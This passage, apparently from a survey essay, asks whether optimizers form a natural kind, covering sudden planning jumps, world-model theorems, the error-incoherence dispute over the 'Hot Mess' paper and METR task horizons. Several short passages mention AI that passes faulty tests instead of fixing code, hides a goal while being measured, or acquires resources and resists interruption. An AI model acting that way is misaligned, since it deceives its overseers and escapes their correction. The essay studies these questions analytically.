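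Raising the reliability of each step from 0.50 to 0.90 adds only 12 percentage points to the success rate, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds another 70. The average number of wrong steps falls in proportion to the improvement throughout. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that widely spaced measurements make the effect look stronger. A researcher with just two checkpoints, at 0.90 and 0.99, might conclude that planning had appeared suddenly between them.

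Continuous measures can mislead as well. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that two common continuous measures for multiple-choice tests fail to reflect whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. One is based on the probability the model gives to the right option. That probability might rise from 1 to 25 percent when the model has learned only that answers are letters from A to D.

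The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. Suppose each of the four letters is correct equally often. A model that always gives A 70 percent and the others 10 percent each has an average score of 1.02, while one that gives every letter 25 percent scores 0.75. Moving gradually from the first set of probabilities to the second would improve the score smoothly, even though the model's probabilities would still not depend on the question.

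According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the same researchers found that some abilities appear only when a model's training loss falls below a certain point, and that continuous measures don't remove this threshold. They did not test planning. Given the 20-step calculation, a jump in success on long plans is weak evidence of a new mechanism unless the reliability of individual steps also jumps.

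### A jump in planning on star graphs

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports a jump in planning that is harder to attribute to the metric. The task uses star graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The model receives a list of connections between randomly numbered nodes and has to name the first node on the way from the centre to the end of a given branch. Every branch looks the same near the centre, so the model must trace the connections, and it must do this in a single pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

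A transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned this in two stages. It first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is right 25 percent of the time if there are four branches. Its accuracy on new graphs then rose to nearly 100 percent, a change the paper calls "notably abrupt". In unsuccessful runs, the model memorized its training graphs and stayed at chance on new ones. Language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters went through the same two stages when the researchers trained them further on the task.

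The small transformer's loss on new graphs, which is a continuous measure, also dropped sharply. Multiplying errors over many steps can't explain much of the jump either, because the branches it mastered were only three steps long. A model that traced each step correctly half the time, and guessed among four branches whenever the trace failed, would be right about 34 percent of the time. With a reliability of 70 percent per step, it would be right about 51 percent of the time. Slow improvement would therefore have produced a visible climb in accuracy. This is good evidence that performance on a planning task can improve suddenly.

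The reward scheme may have caused the jump, however. Each model trained on branches of only one length and received credit only for the final answer, so tracing two steps out of three earned no credit. Language models trained directly on six-step problems never rose above chance, but some trained on five-step problems could then solve problems of up to eight steps. Language models trained to write out the whole trace learned even 20-step problems within about 20 updates.

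*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) had already shown that small transformers can learn to search graphs from carefully chosen training examples. Xu and colleagues attribute that success partly to the mixture of short and long problems. A longer branch only requires repeating the same operation, so a model can extend a skill it already has. The Sokoban agent also earns a reward for each box it places. This could explain why the Sokoban plans took longer to develop, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

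The star-graph results don't establish that the mechanism formed suddenly. In models that succeeded on graphs with at least three branches, attention concentrated on the correct branch and moved from its end back to the centre over successive layers. In unsuccessful models, attention was spread evenly over the branches. But the researchers measured attention in the trained models, so this backward tracing could have formed gradually before accuracy rose.

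### Delayed generalization

When small networks learn arithmetic, their performance can jump long after the mechanism behind it has started to form. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. One network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within about 1,000 steps, but took almost a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

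In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out how a similar network performed modular addition and tracked the parts of its method through training. The general method formed gradually while the network still relied on memorized answers and did badly on new examples. Its performance on new examples improved sharply only later, as training removed the memorized answers. To find out whether planning also forms gradually before performance improves, researchers could probe and alter the star-graph transformer at many checkpoints just before its accuracy jumps.

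Language models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing may follow a similar course. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes two stages of training, in which models first pick up basic skills quickly and then slowly learn to link them into an overall plan. The ability to solve certain problems can still appear suddenly, when a model masters the words and phrases that organize its reasoning.

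Not every model goes through the early stage. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that some models begin exploring strategies almost immediately. In one Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, the variety of strategic phrases rose throughout training. This is evidence that written planning changes gradually, but a model can use more varied phrases without making better plans, and its writing may not match its internal computation.

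### Runs that split into two groups

Most studies train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many, although they tested abilities other than planning. In one experiment, they taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed.

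To check whether the split into two groups came from requiring exactly correct answers, they took the highest loss on any single token in each answer and averaged it over the problems. The runs still formed two groups on this continuous measure.

Another experiment trained transformers to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fit both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. Transformers with three layers clustered around 70 percent accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most of the 80 runs followed the English rule every time, while some consistently followed the word-order rule.

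The researchers also reset the final parts of a small Qwen2.5 language model 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0 and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. The split also appeared in the loss, and the dip test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The split mainly separated models that had learned the answer format from those that had not, so it is weaker evidence of a difference in reasoning.

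These results show that an apparent jump between model sizes can come from random variation between training runs. Suppose 40 percent of runs succeed at one size and 60 percent at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size could easily see failure followed by success, although the probability of success rose by only 20 percentage points. In the addition experiment, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but there was also a real threshold at three layers. No run with fewer layers succeeded, and a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three. Successful runs became the majority only at larger sizes.

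If planning followed the same pattern, Sokoban agents trained with 200 different seeds would separate into those that plan and those that don't. The 2025 analysis of the Sokoban network's plan channels examined only five networks and found plans in all of them. If only half of all runs learned to plan, the chance of finding plans in all five would be about 3 percent, so an even split is unlikely. But if 10 percent of runs failed to plan, the chance would still be 59 percent, so the result doesn't rule out a small share of failures.

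### Planning across model sizes

Simple planning seems to emerge fairly gradually as language models get larger. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model that plans to write "accountant" should first write "an". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote the more common "a". Performance improved smoothly in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that required it.

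The mechanism was partly present before performance became reliable. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters already had features representing the planned word, though far fewer were active when the models failed. When the researchers multiplied these features' activations by five in failed cases, the models became much more likely to write "an". But the same models showed no strong backward planning when they wrote rhymes. The paper suggests that models learn separate planning mechanisms for different tasks, starting with common ones that reduce the loss most.

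Results on whether models plan rhymes depend on how planning is measured inside the model. *Where's the Plan?* found that information about the coming rhyme became easier to read from inside the model as models grew, in all three model families it tested. But changing that information affected the rhyme only in models of particular sizes and families. This second result gives some support to the claim that planning can appear suddenly as models get larger. However, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that a model of the same size trained with a different seed might behave differently.

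On star graphs, far larger models plan only a few steps further. The transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to trace three steps, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to trace five. Xu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, with written reasoning switched off and no worked examples. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 on three-step problems, 0.86 on four, 0.46 on five and 0.19 on six. This model's planning depth therefore has no sharp limit, even though the small transformer learned to trace three steps suddenly.

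## Whether the tests pick out the same systems

If optimizers are a natural kind, a system that passes one of the tests should usually pass the others. But some systems pass one and fail another. A theorem prover searches through a huge number of possible proofs, but it doesn't push anything outside the computer towards an outcome. A thermostat keeps a room warm without comparing options. A large enough lookup table could make the same moves as a planner without planning. So the properties can occur separately, but we can't tell from a few examples how often they do in trained systems.

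### Solving problems and steering the world

The 2019 essay *Two senses of “optimizer”*, by someone who worked on the 2019 definition, argues that the word can mean either something that solves a computational problem or something that pushes its environment in a particular direction.

A linear program solver ranks options by an explicit criterion but does not carry out the best one. A workshop might use a solver to find the most profitable mix of chairs and tables it can make with 100 hours of labour and 60 planks. If nobody acts on the answer, the workshop's profits stay the same.

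The essay's opposite example is a simple reinforcement learning agent that keeps a table of how much reward it expects from each action in each situation. If it expects 2 points from turning left at a junction and 5 from turning right, it turns right. If it then gets only 3 points, it lowers the 5 slightly. With practice, it reliably steers towards reward. According to the essay, this agent runs no internal optimization algorithm. That is debatable, because the agent compares the entries for its current situation and picks the highest. But an image classifier also compares the scores of its labels and picks the highest, and Hubinger and colleagues don't count classifiers as optimizers.

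Some arguments about AI risk move from one meaning to the other. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines software that searches for solutions so cleverly that it finds a plan to acquire more computers and stop people from interrupting it. The essay objects that a powerful search doesn't by itself give a system any tendency to act on the world. One commenter tried to show how such a tendency could arise, using the example of a system that looks for whichever program will answer a question fastest. The fastest program might be one that sends out radio signals, breaks into a bank account and buys better hardware. The commenter conceded that the problem disappears if the system ranks programs by a fixed estimate of their running time instead of their actual speed.

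Another commenter argued that every solver optimizes its environment, since a computer is a physical object and running a program changes it. The essay responds by comparing a computer that solves linear programs very quickly with one that solves them and also tries to stop people from turning it off. The first might be the better solver, so the difference between them isn't one of power.

However, the same search procedure can be used both to solve a problem and to steer the world. If someone encoded how the world works as a logic problem and used a solver to find actions that would achieve a goal, carrying out those actions would steer the world. Search is therefore better understood as a component of some steering systems than as a separate kind of system.

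### Selection and control

Abram Demski drew a similar distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try many options, learn how good each one is, and output the best. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt, and each move affects which moves are possible later. The 2019 definition covers selection but leaves out controllers that don't search, and Demski thinks some of these are powerful systems. A guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and calculate its course by formula, so it can have a model and an objective without searching. A plant, by contrast, is like a very complicated thermostat, and no single part of it represents its target.

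Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller, because it has to win the game it is playing, but it chooses each move by selection. Its search also contains something like control, because each position it examines uses computing time it can't get back.

Demski tried several ways to make the distinction between selection and control exact, and found exceptions to all of them. One was that only selection gets perfect feedback on each option. But gradient descent often gets noisy feedback, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller. The effort needed to get feedback also varies continuously. An engineer who can simulate bridge designs with almost no effort can test a million of them and pick the best. As each test takes more work, the engineer tests fewer, and one who can't test any has to get the design right the first time.

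He also suspects that the distinction may separate ways of analysing systems more than systems themselves. Someone who asks how well a chess program plays against people is treating it as a controller, while someone who studies its search is treating it as a selection process. This complicates the view that "optimizer" covers two kinds of system, as "jade" covers two minerals, because a chess program does both selection and control, while no piece of jade is both minerals. Selection and control are better treated as two properties, which leaves open why they would occur together.

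### What pursuing many goals requires

One possible link is practical, since the best known way to build a very powerful controller, as Demski notes, is to put a search inside it. This reflects what engineers know how to do, and training might find other designs.

A theorem provides a link that doesn't depend on the design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that can achieve enough different goals must have learned how its surroundings respond to its actions. By a world model they mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They make four main assumptions:

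- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest one.
- For goals up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

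The proof recovers the model by giving the agent a choice between goals. For example, a robot might be pushing a stiff door that opens with probability 0.7 and closes again after each push. A researcher tells the robot to push ten times and open the door either at most k times or more than k times. The two options begin with different actions, so the robot's first action shows which one it has chosen.

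| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% |
| 6 | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 62% | 38% |
| 8 | 85% | 15% |

A robot that always chooses the likelier option switches at k = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.7. A door that opened with probability 0.73 would give the same result, so a more precise estimate takes more pushes and therefore a deeper goal. A robot that achieves only half the best possible success rate might switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate between 0.6 and 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model, with an error of at most

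√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the robot achieves half the best possible success rate on goals 201 steps deep (100 pushes), the error for the door is at most about 0.065. So even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. But the model can still miss rare events. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the same formula allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself.

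Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked. But the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover an existing model. It does not show that agents built without a model develop one.

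The result doesn't hold for short-sighted agents, which pursue only goals they must reach in the next step. Someone who will win a prize if a coin lands heads, and can choose which of two coins to toss, only needs to know which coin is more likely to land heads. The choice is the same whether the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices can be compatible with any value of a given probability.

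The theorem links the ability to pursue many goals to knowledge of the world, but it doesn't establish the other properties. It applies to any policy, whatever computation produces it. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and every history would therefore contain a world model in this sense, because a researcher could work out the probabilities from its entries. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the model exists, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The result also doesn't require the agent to have its own objective, since each goal is given as an instruction.

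It also gives a reason for two of the tests to disagree. Richens and Everitt had earlier proved that adapting to enough changes in the environment requires knowledge of causes. Pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment can require less. For instance, an agent might know that a room's temperature and its thermometer reading always rise together. That could be enough for any goal involving the two, but if someone heats the thermometer with a lighter, the agent also needs to know which causes the other. A system could therefore be easy to retarget and still fail to adapt when its actions have new effects.

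### The good regulator theorem

Many writers have cited a result from 1970 for a similar conclusion. Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby claimed to prove that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator here is anything that keeps an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat.

Richens and colleagues explain that the proof shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best regulator responds to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this fixed rule a model, even though the rule could be to do the same thing in every state. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth adds that their mathematics assumes a regulator with perfect information about the system. Such a regulator would not need to infer the system's state from partial evidence, which is a large part of what people usually mean by modelling.

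Wentworth replaced the good regulator theorem with one in which the best and simplest regulator must build a model because it can pass along only a limited amount of information. But a later extension, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that its result concerns only inputs and outputs, so it allows any internal structure that produces the right behaviour. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition of a model used in such results covers systems that don't use one.

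Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model, though the model may be trivial. This makes their theorem much more general than Conant and Ashby's original, but it provides little evidence that thermostats and planners share a structure.

### When behaviour implies structure

To connect behaviour with search, a theorem would have to explain why a system that behaves well is unlikely to be a lookup table. Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) asks whether a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states probably contains a world model and a search process. Alex Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, outlines what a proof would need. He defines agent structure as a world model, a planner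 that uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results. He then proposes a filter:

1. Run every policy in a large class in many different environments.
2. Discard the policies that perform badly.
3. Discard the policies whose descriptions are too long.
4. Ask how much agent structure the remaining policies have.

The limit on length is meant to exclude lookup tables. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations that might occur. With four possible observations at each step, 20 steps require about 1.1 trillion rows, and each further step multiplies the number by four. A planning program can stay the same length however long it runs. The environments also have to vary, because a short rule such as "follow the left-hand wall" finds the exit of any maze without loops.

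Altair hopes to show that policies have more agent structure the longer they run, the better they must perform and the shorter they must be. He says this isn't yet a conjecture, because nobody has defined the amount of agent structure. Some short policies might also perform perfectly without any agent structure, and he would find a proof of that equally exciting.

In the comments on Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint described how a program could plan without the neat structure that Altair has in mind. A planner with that structure first works out the best model of the world, then uses that model to improve its plan. Flint's alternative repeatedly samples many possible models, weights each by how well it fits the evidence, and adjusts the plan slightly for each one. Flint argued that both programs end up with the same plan, but the alternative never stores a best model, and a researcher might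 be unable to separate its modelling from its planning. The alternative also generally needs more computation, so a limit on running time could exclude it even if a limit on length alone did not.

Flint also suggested how the tangled design could become the neat one. A computer could improve a team of robots by copying the best performers each day, which involves no obvious model or plan. To speed this up, engineers could train a program to predict how well each design would do, then search for designs it predicts will do well. The model and the search would then be separate parts.

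Alfred Harwood, who worked on the problem with Altair, says an answer would be useful because knowing that a program has agent-like structure helps people predict what it will do in untested situations. A natural kind should support this sort of inference, but so far the inference rests on plausible arguments about size and speed rather than a proof.

### Levels of information processing

Another approach divides systems into levels. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* proposes three classes. Class I systems respond to each input without memory. Class II systems can remember earlier inputs but always apply the same rule. In Class III systems, the rule itself changes in response to the system's own outputs. In symbols,

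R_t = T_t[I_t] + ε_t and T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t)

where I_t is the input at time t, R_t is the output, ε_t is random error, T_t is the current rule and G is the way the rule changes. The paper argues that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't enough.

The paper separates these levels by definition and illustrates them with simulations, but it doesn't prove that agency requires Class III or that the boundaries follow from anything more basic. Its Class III example is a memristor, an electronic component whose resistance depends on its past inputs, with an added mechanism that adjusts its sensitivity. The speed of this adjustment can vary continuously. At zero the rule never changes, so the device belongs in Class II, while any speed above zero puts it in Class III.

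The boundary also depends on what counts as part of the rule. An ordinary memristor's response changes with its history, but the paper puts it in Class II because its governing equations stay the same. The adaptive version's equations also stay the same if one treats its changing sensitivity as another form of memory. Even thermostats are hard to place. The paper lists on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II.

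Accepting the classes anyway adds another disagreement between tests. An A* planner always applies the same rule to the map it receives, so it isn't in Class III, although it is one of the clearest optimizers under the 2019 definition. The adaptive memristor is in Class III but doesn't plan.

### Comparing the results

The table covers five of the tests. Its verdicts on the first five systems come from reasoning about how those systems work, and those on the four trained networks come from experiments.

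| System | Agent or device? | Recovers from disturbance | Adapts to new effects of its actions | Searches | Small edit changes its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* planner | Untested | Yes | Depends on the description | Yes | Yes |
| Linear program solver | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes | Yes |
| Table of A* routes to one place | Untested | If moved, but not if a road closes | No | No | No |
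| Thermostat | Depends on the priors | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Bottle cap | Untested | No | No | No | No |
| Sokoban network | Untested | Usually, after changes to its plan | Untested | Disputed | Untested |
| Leela's network alone | Untested | Untested | Untested | Some look-ahead | Untested |
| Maze network | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Partly |
| π0.5 robot model | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Yes, for familiar tasks |

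The thermostat and the A* planner agree on recovery and retargeting but disagree on search, which counts against optimizers being a sharply distinct kind. Some entries depend on the choice of description or priors, which gives some support to the view that the category is relative to the observer, but most verdicts on the simple systems don't. However, people chose many of these systems as examples because they separate the properties, so the rows are weak evidence of how often the properties occur together. The trained networks would be better evidence, but 15 of their 20 cells are untested, and only the Sokoban network has results for more than one test.

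The table alone is not enough to distinguish a cluster with vague edges from a continuum without clusters. The arguments about varied goals, size and speed weakly favour a cluster, because they describe pressures that could make the properties occur together. Those pressures hardly affect a thermostat, which has one simple task, but they would be strong for a system that must pursue many goals in many environments with limited memory and time. If the cluster is real, systems with only some of the properties should become rarer as training demands a wider range of goals. If all combinations stay equally common, a continuum is the better description.

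## Applying the tests to language models

Developers train language models on more varied tasks than almost any other AI system, so if the properties of optimizers tend to occur together, these models are a good place to look for that pattern. However, the same test can give different results for the three systems that people call "language models": a network that has learned only to predict text, the same network after reinforcement learning, and a program that runs the network in a loop with tools and memory.

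### Three systems with one name

A text predictor learns to give a probability to every possible next token in existing documents. If it has a goal, that goal may be accurate prediction, since that is what training rewards. Such a predictor wouldn't necessarily try to make text easier to predict, for instance by repeating one sentence forever. Training doesn't reward this, because the next token comes from the document whatever the model outputs.

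Another candidate for the target is the goal of whichever author or character the model is imitating. The model continues a sales pitch by selling and a customer's refusal by refusing, so a small change to the prompt can change the outcome completely. This counts against the text predictor on Alex Flint's test, which requires a system to reach the same target from many starting points.

Reinforcement learning changes the situation because the model generates its own text and its reward depends on the result. In programming, for example, the reward may depend on whether the code passes a set of tests. The model's goal could then be to do what the user asked or to pass the tests. Researchers can distinguish these goals by giving the model faulty tests and seeing whether it fixes the program or writes code that only passes the tests.

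A program called a scaffold can run a language model in a loop, executing the model's commands on a computer, returning the results and often saving notes for later steps. The system's goal may be an instruction in those notes, so editing one line could change the goal without affecting the system's skill. The scaffold can also supply persistence that the model lacks. If a model fixes a bug in 20 percent of independent attempts, a scaffold that makes up to ten attempts, stopping when the tests pass, will succeed about 89 percent of the time. The system as a whole recovers from failure, although the model may have no record of earlier attempts.

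| System | Candidate goals | Experiment that could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Text predictor | Accurate prediction, or the imitated author's goal | Check whether it prefers text that makes later words easier to predict |
| Model after reinforcement learning | The user's request, or whatever earned reward | Give it tests that accept a wrong solution |
| Model in a loop | The stored instruction, a goal of the model's own, or the scaffold's stopping rule | Change the instruction halfway, or remove the stopping rule |

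### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Another way to look for a persistent goal is to give a model the same task many times and compare its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reason that a model pursuing the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a model without a stable goal should fail in different ways. They divide a model's error into two parts:

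error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how widely its answers spread around their average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over all questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, when all the error comes from variation between attempts.

For a programming task, passing a test scores 1 and failing it scores 0. If a model passes a test in 18 of 30 runs, its average score is 0.6. The squared bias is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and the variance is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. The total error is 0.40, so error-incoherence is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60 percent.

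With a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so a model that passes 90 percent of the time scores 90 percent. With several tests, the score also depends on how the failures are distributed. A model that always passes five of ten tests and always fails the others scores 0, while one that passes each test half the time scores 50 percent. A model that fails a test for a new reason every time still counts as consistent, because the score records only the failure. Multiple-choice questions give more information about how errors vary, since a model can choose different wrong answers.

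### Results for reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in summer 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included answering questions about science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and AI safety, and fixing software bugs (SWE-bench). They collected at least 30 samples per question. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers in almost every sample.

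The researchers grouped questions by the average length of a model's reasoning and found that error-incoherence rose with length across all the tasks and frontier models they measured. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but the longer answers had much higher error-incoherence.

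*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that long plausible arguments could support more of the answers to a question than short ones, which might support only one or two. This explanation doesn't depend on the models, and comparing answers to the same question doesn't rule it out. Another result suggests that length alone isn't the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

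Model size had mixed effects on error-incoherence. In Qwen3 models, it fell with size on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, and the data were noisy. It also rose with size on the hardest questions in Google's Gemma 3 models, but not in Meta's Llama 3 models. Better accuracy can itself cause such a rise. If a small model always chooses the same wrong answer and a larger one chooses the right answer half the time, the larger model has higher error-incoherence.

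Hägele and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models before and after training for reasoning. Accuracy rose faster with model size in the reasoning versions, which they attribute to reinforcement learning. But they took the other versions' answers directly from their probabilities, without letting them write anything, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning in writing.

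Error-incoherence also depends on how people run the model. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers without affecting the bias. If the squared bias is 0.1 and the variance is 0.3, error-incoherence is 75 percent. Averaging eight answers cuts the variance to 0.0375 and error-incoherence to 27 percent without changing the model's parameters. An agent acting in the world often can't average its actions this way, because some of them, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

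### Transformers trained to imitate an optimizer

To study the question in a simpler setting, the researchers trained transformers to imitate an optimizer that looks for the lowest point of

f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

Here x is a position given by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A sets how steeply the function rises in each direction. A has a condition number of 50, so the function rises 50 times as much in its steepest direction as in its shallowest. The optimizer moves downhill in steps of length 0.005.

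Hägele and colleagues recorded 20,000 paths taken by an optimizer, each 4,096 steps long. They trained transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict the next step from the current position. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance. They conclude that models learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

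Variance has a different meaning in this experiment. The transformers always chose their most probable output, so repeating a run would have produced the same path. The variance came from the different starting points. This makes the experiment a version of Flint's test, because a model has low variance if it ends up in the same place wherever it starts.

Bias is harder to interpret, because it depends on the average of the final positions. If the starting points surrounded the lowest point evenly, a model that never moved would have almost no bias, and nearly all its error would be variance. Low bias therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the objective. The paper's sample paths, in which larger models followed the optimizer's route for longer, are better evidence.

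RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the small models missed the lowest point because they lacked skill, not because they were aiming elsewhere. If so, the fall in bias shows growing ability and is weak evidence of how a model with a wrong goal would behave.

Even the best of these transformers may not be an optimizer under the 2019 definition, although Hägele and colleagues describe the experiment as an attempt to train a mesa-optimizer. The function never changed, so a model could learn which step to take at each position without comparing options. Training on many functions, with the current one supplied as an input, would better test whether a model can search.

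### Whether language models are optimizers by default

Hägele and colleagues argue that before reinforcement learning, language models are dynamical systems and not optimizers. A dynamical system is one whose present state determines what it does next, or at least how likely each next state is. A language model fits this description because each token it writes becomes part of the text from which it computes the next. Flint's program for finding the square root of 2 also fits, because it computes each estimate from the previous one, so the description leaves open whether a language model optimizes.

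They add that the systems that optimize a fixed loss have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems, which means that a system drawn at random has zero probability of being one of them. They conclude that nobody should expect AI systems to act as optimizers without considerable effort.

RobertM's essay answers with a passage by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, which notes that systems that write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero, yet training produces them. Training pushes systems towards behaviour that scores well rather than drawing them at random. Sohl-Dickstein, senior author of *The Hot Mess of AI*, replied that this is correct and "is the point", because developers have to work hard for almost every useful property. But then the measure-zero argument gives no reason to think that optimization is harder to train than grammar, which language models have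 learned very well.

The argument also depends on requiring the program to minimize one exact loss. Flint's program, with the step size used earlier, replaces x with x × (1.4 − 0.2x²). If an error changes 0.2 to 0.21, the program settles at about 1.380 instead of 1.414. It no longer minimizes the original loss, but it still returns to a target after a disturbance. It would still do so after any small enough change to either number, so the set of programs of this form that settle on some target does not have measure zero.

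### The dispute over "incoherence"

The first version of the paper called its measure simply "incoherence". RobertM considers a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It makes almost no errors but counts as almost 100 percent incoherent, because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. A commenter added that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

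Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought the nearly perfect one would be reassuring, because any unintended goals it pursued would differ between runs. In another reply, the authors conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They distinguished this from making few errors and from making related errors within a single run.

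The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence". Hägele and colleagues also revised their blog post, and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for sloppy writing in the original. They had called the results "evidence" that future failures may look like industrial accidents, and now call them "a piece of evidence". They still describe large transformers as "natively dynamical systems, not optimizers".

Consistency within a run matters more than consistency between runs for deciding whether a model is an optimizer. A model could adopt a different goal in each of 30 runs and pursue each competently. Its error-incoherence would be high even though it searched for ways to reach its goal in every run. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* similarly argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

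The two sides also disagree about models that hide a goal. RobertM complains in the essay that the paper assumes such models don't exist. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently achieve an outcome that nobody intended. But RobertM had already pointed out to a commenter that such a model could look friendly while researchers were measuring it. Its measured errors might then all be random, so Sohl-Dickstein's answer works only if the tests include situations in which the model acts on its hidden goal.

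### Success on long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has collected the best-known evidence that language models can work towards one result over many steps. Its 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs an agent six times on each task, and fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time.

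*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives time horizons of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate is very uncertain (95 percent confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The choice of statistical method also matters more as models approach the top of the range of task lengths. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

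METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the results useful.

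Long tasks are relevant to goal-directedness because, to succeed, an agent must keep working towards the same result as its situation changes. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and the agent has to remember what it has tried.

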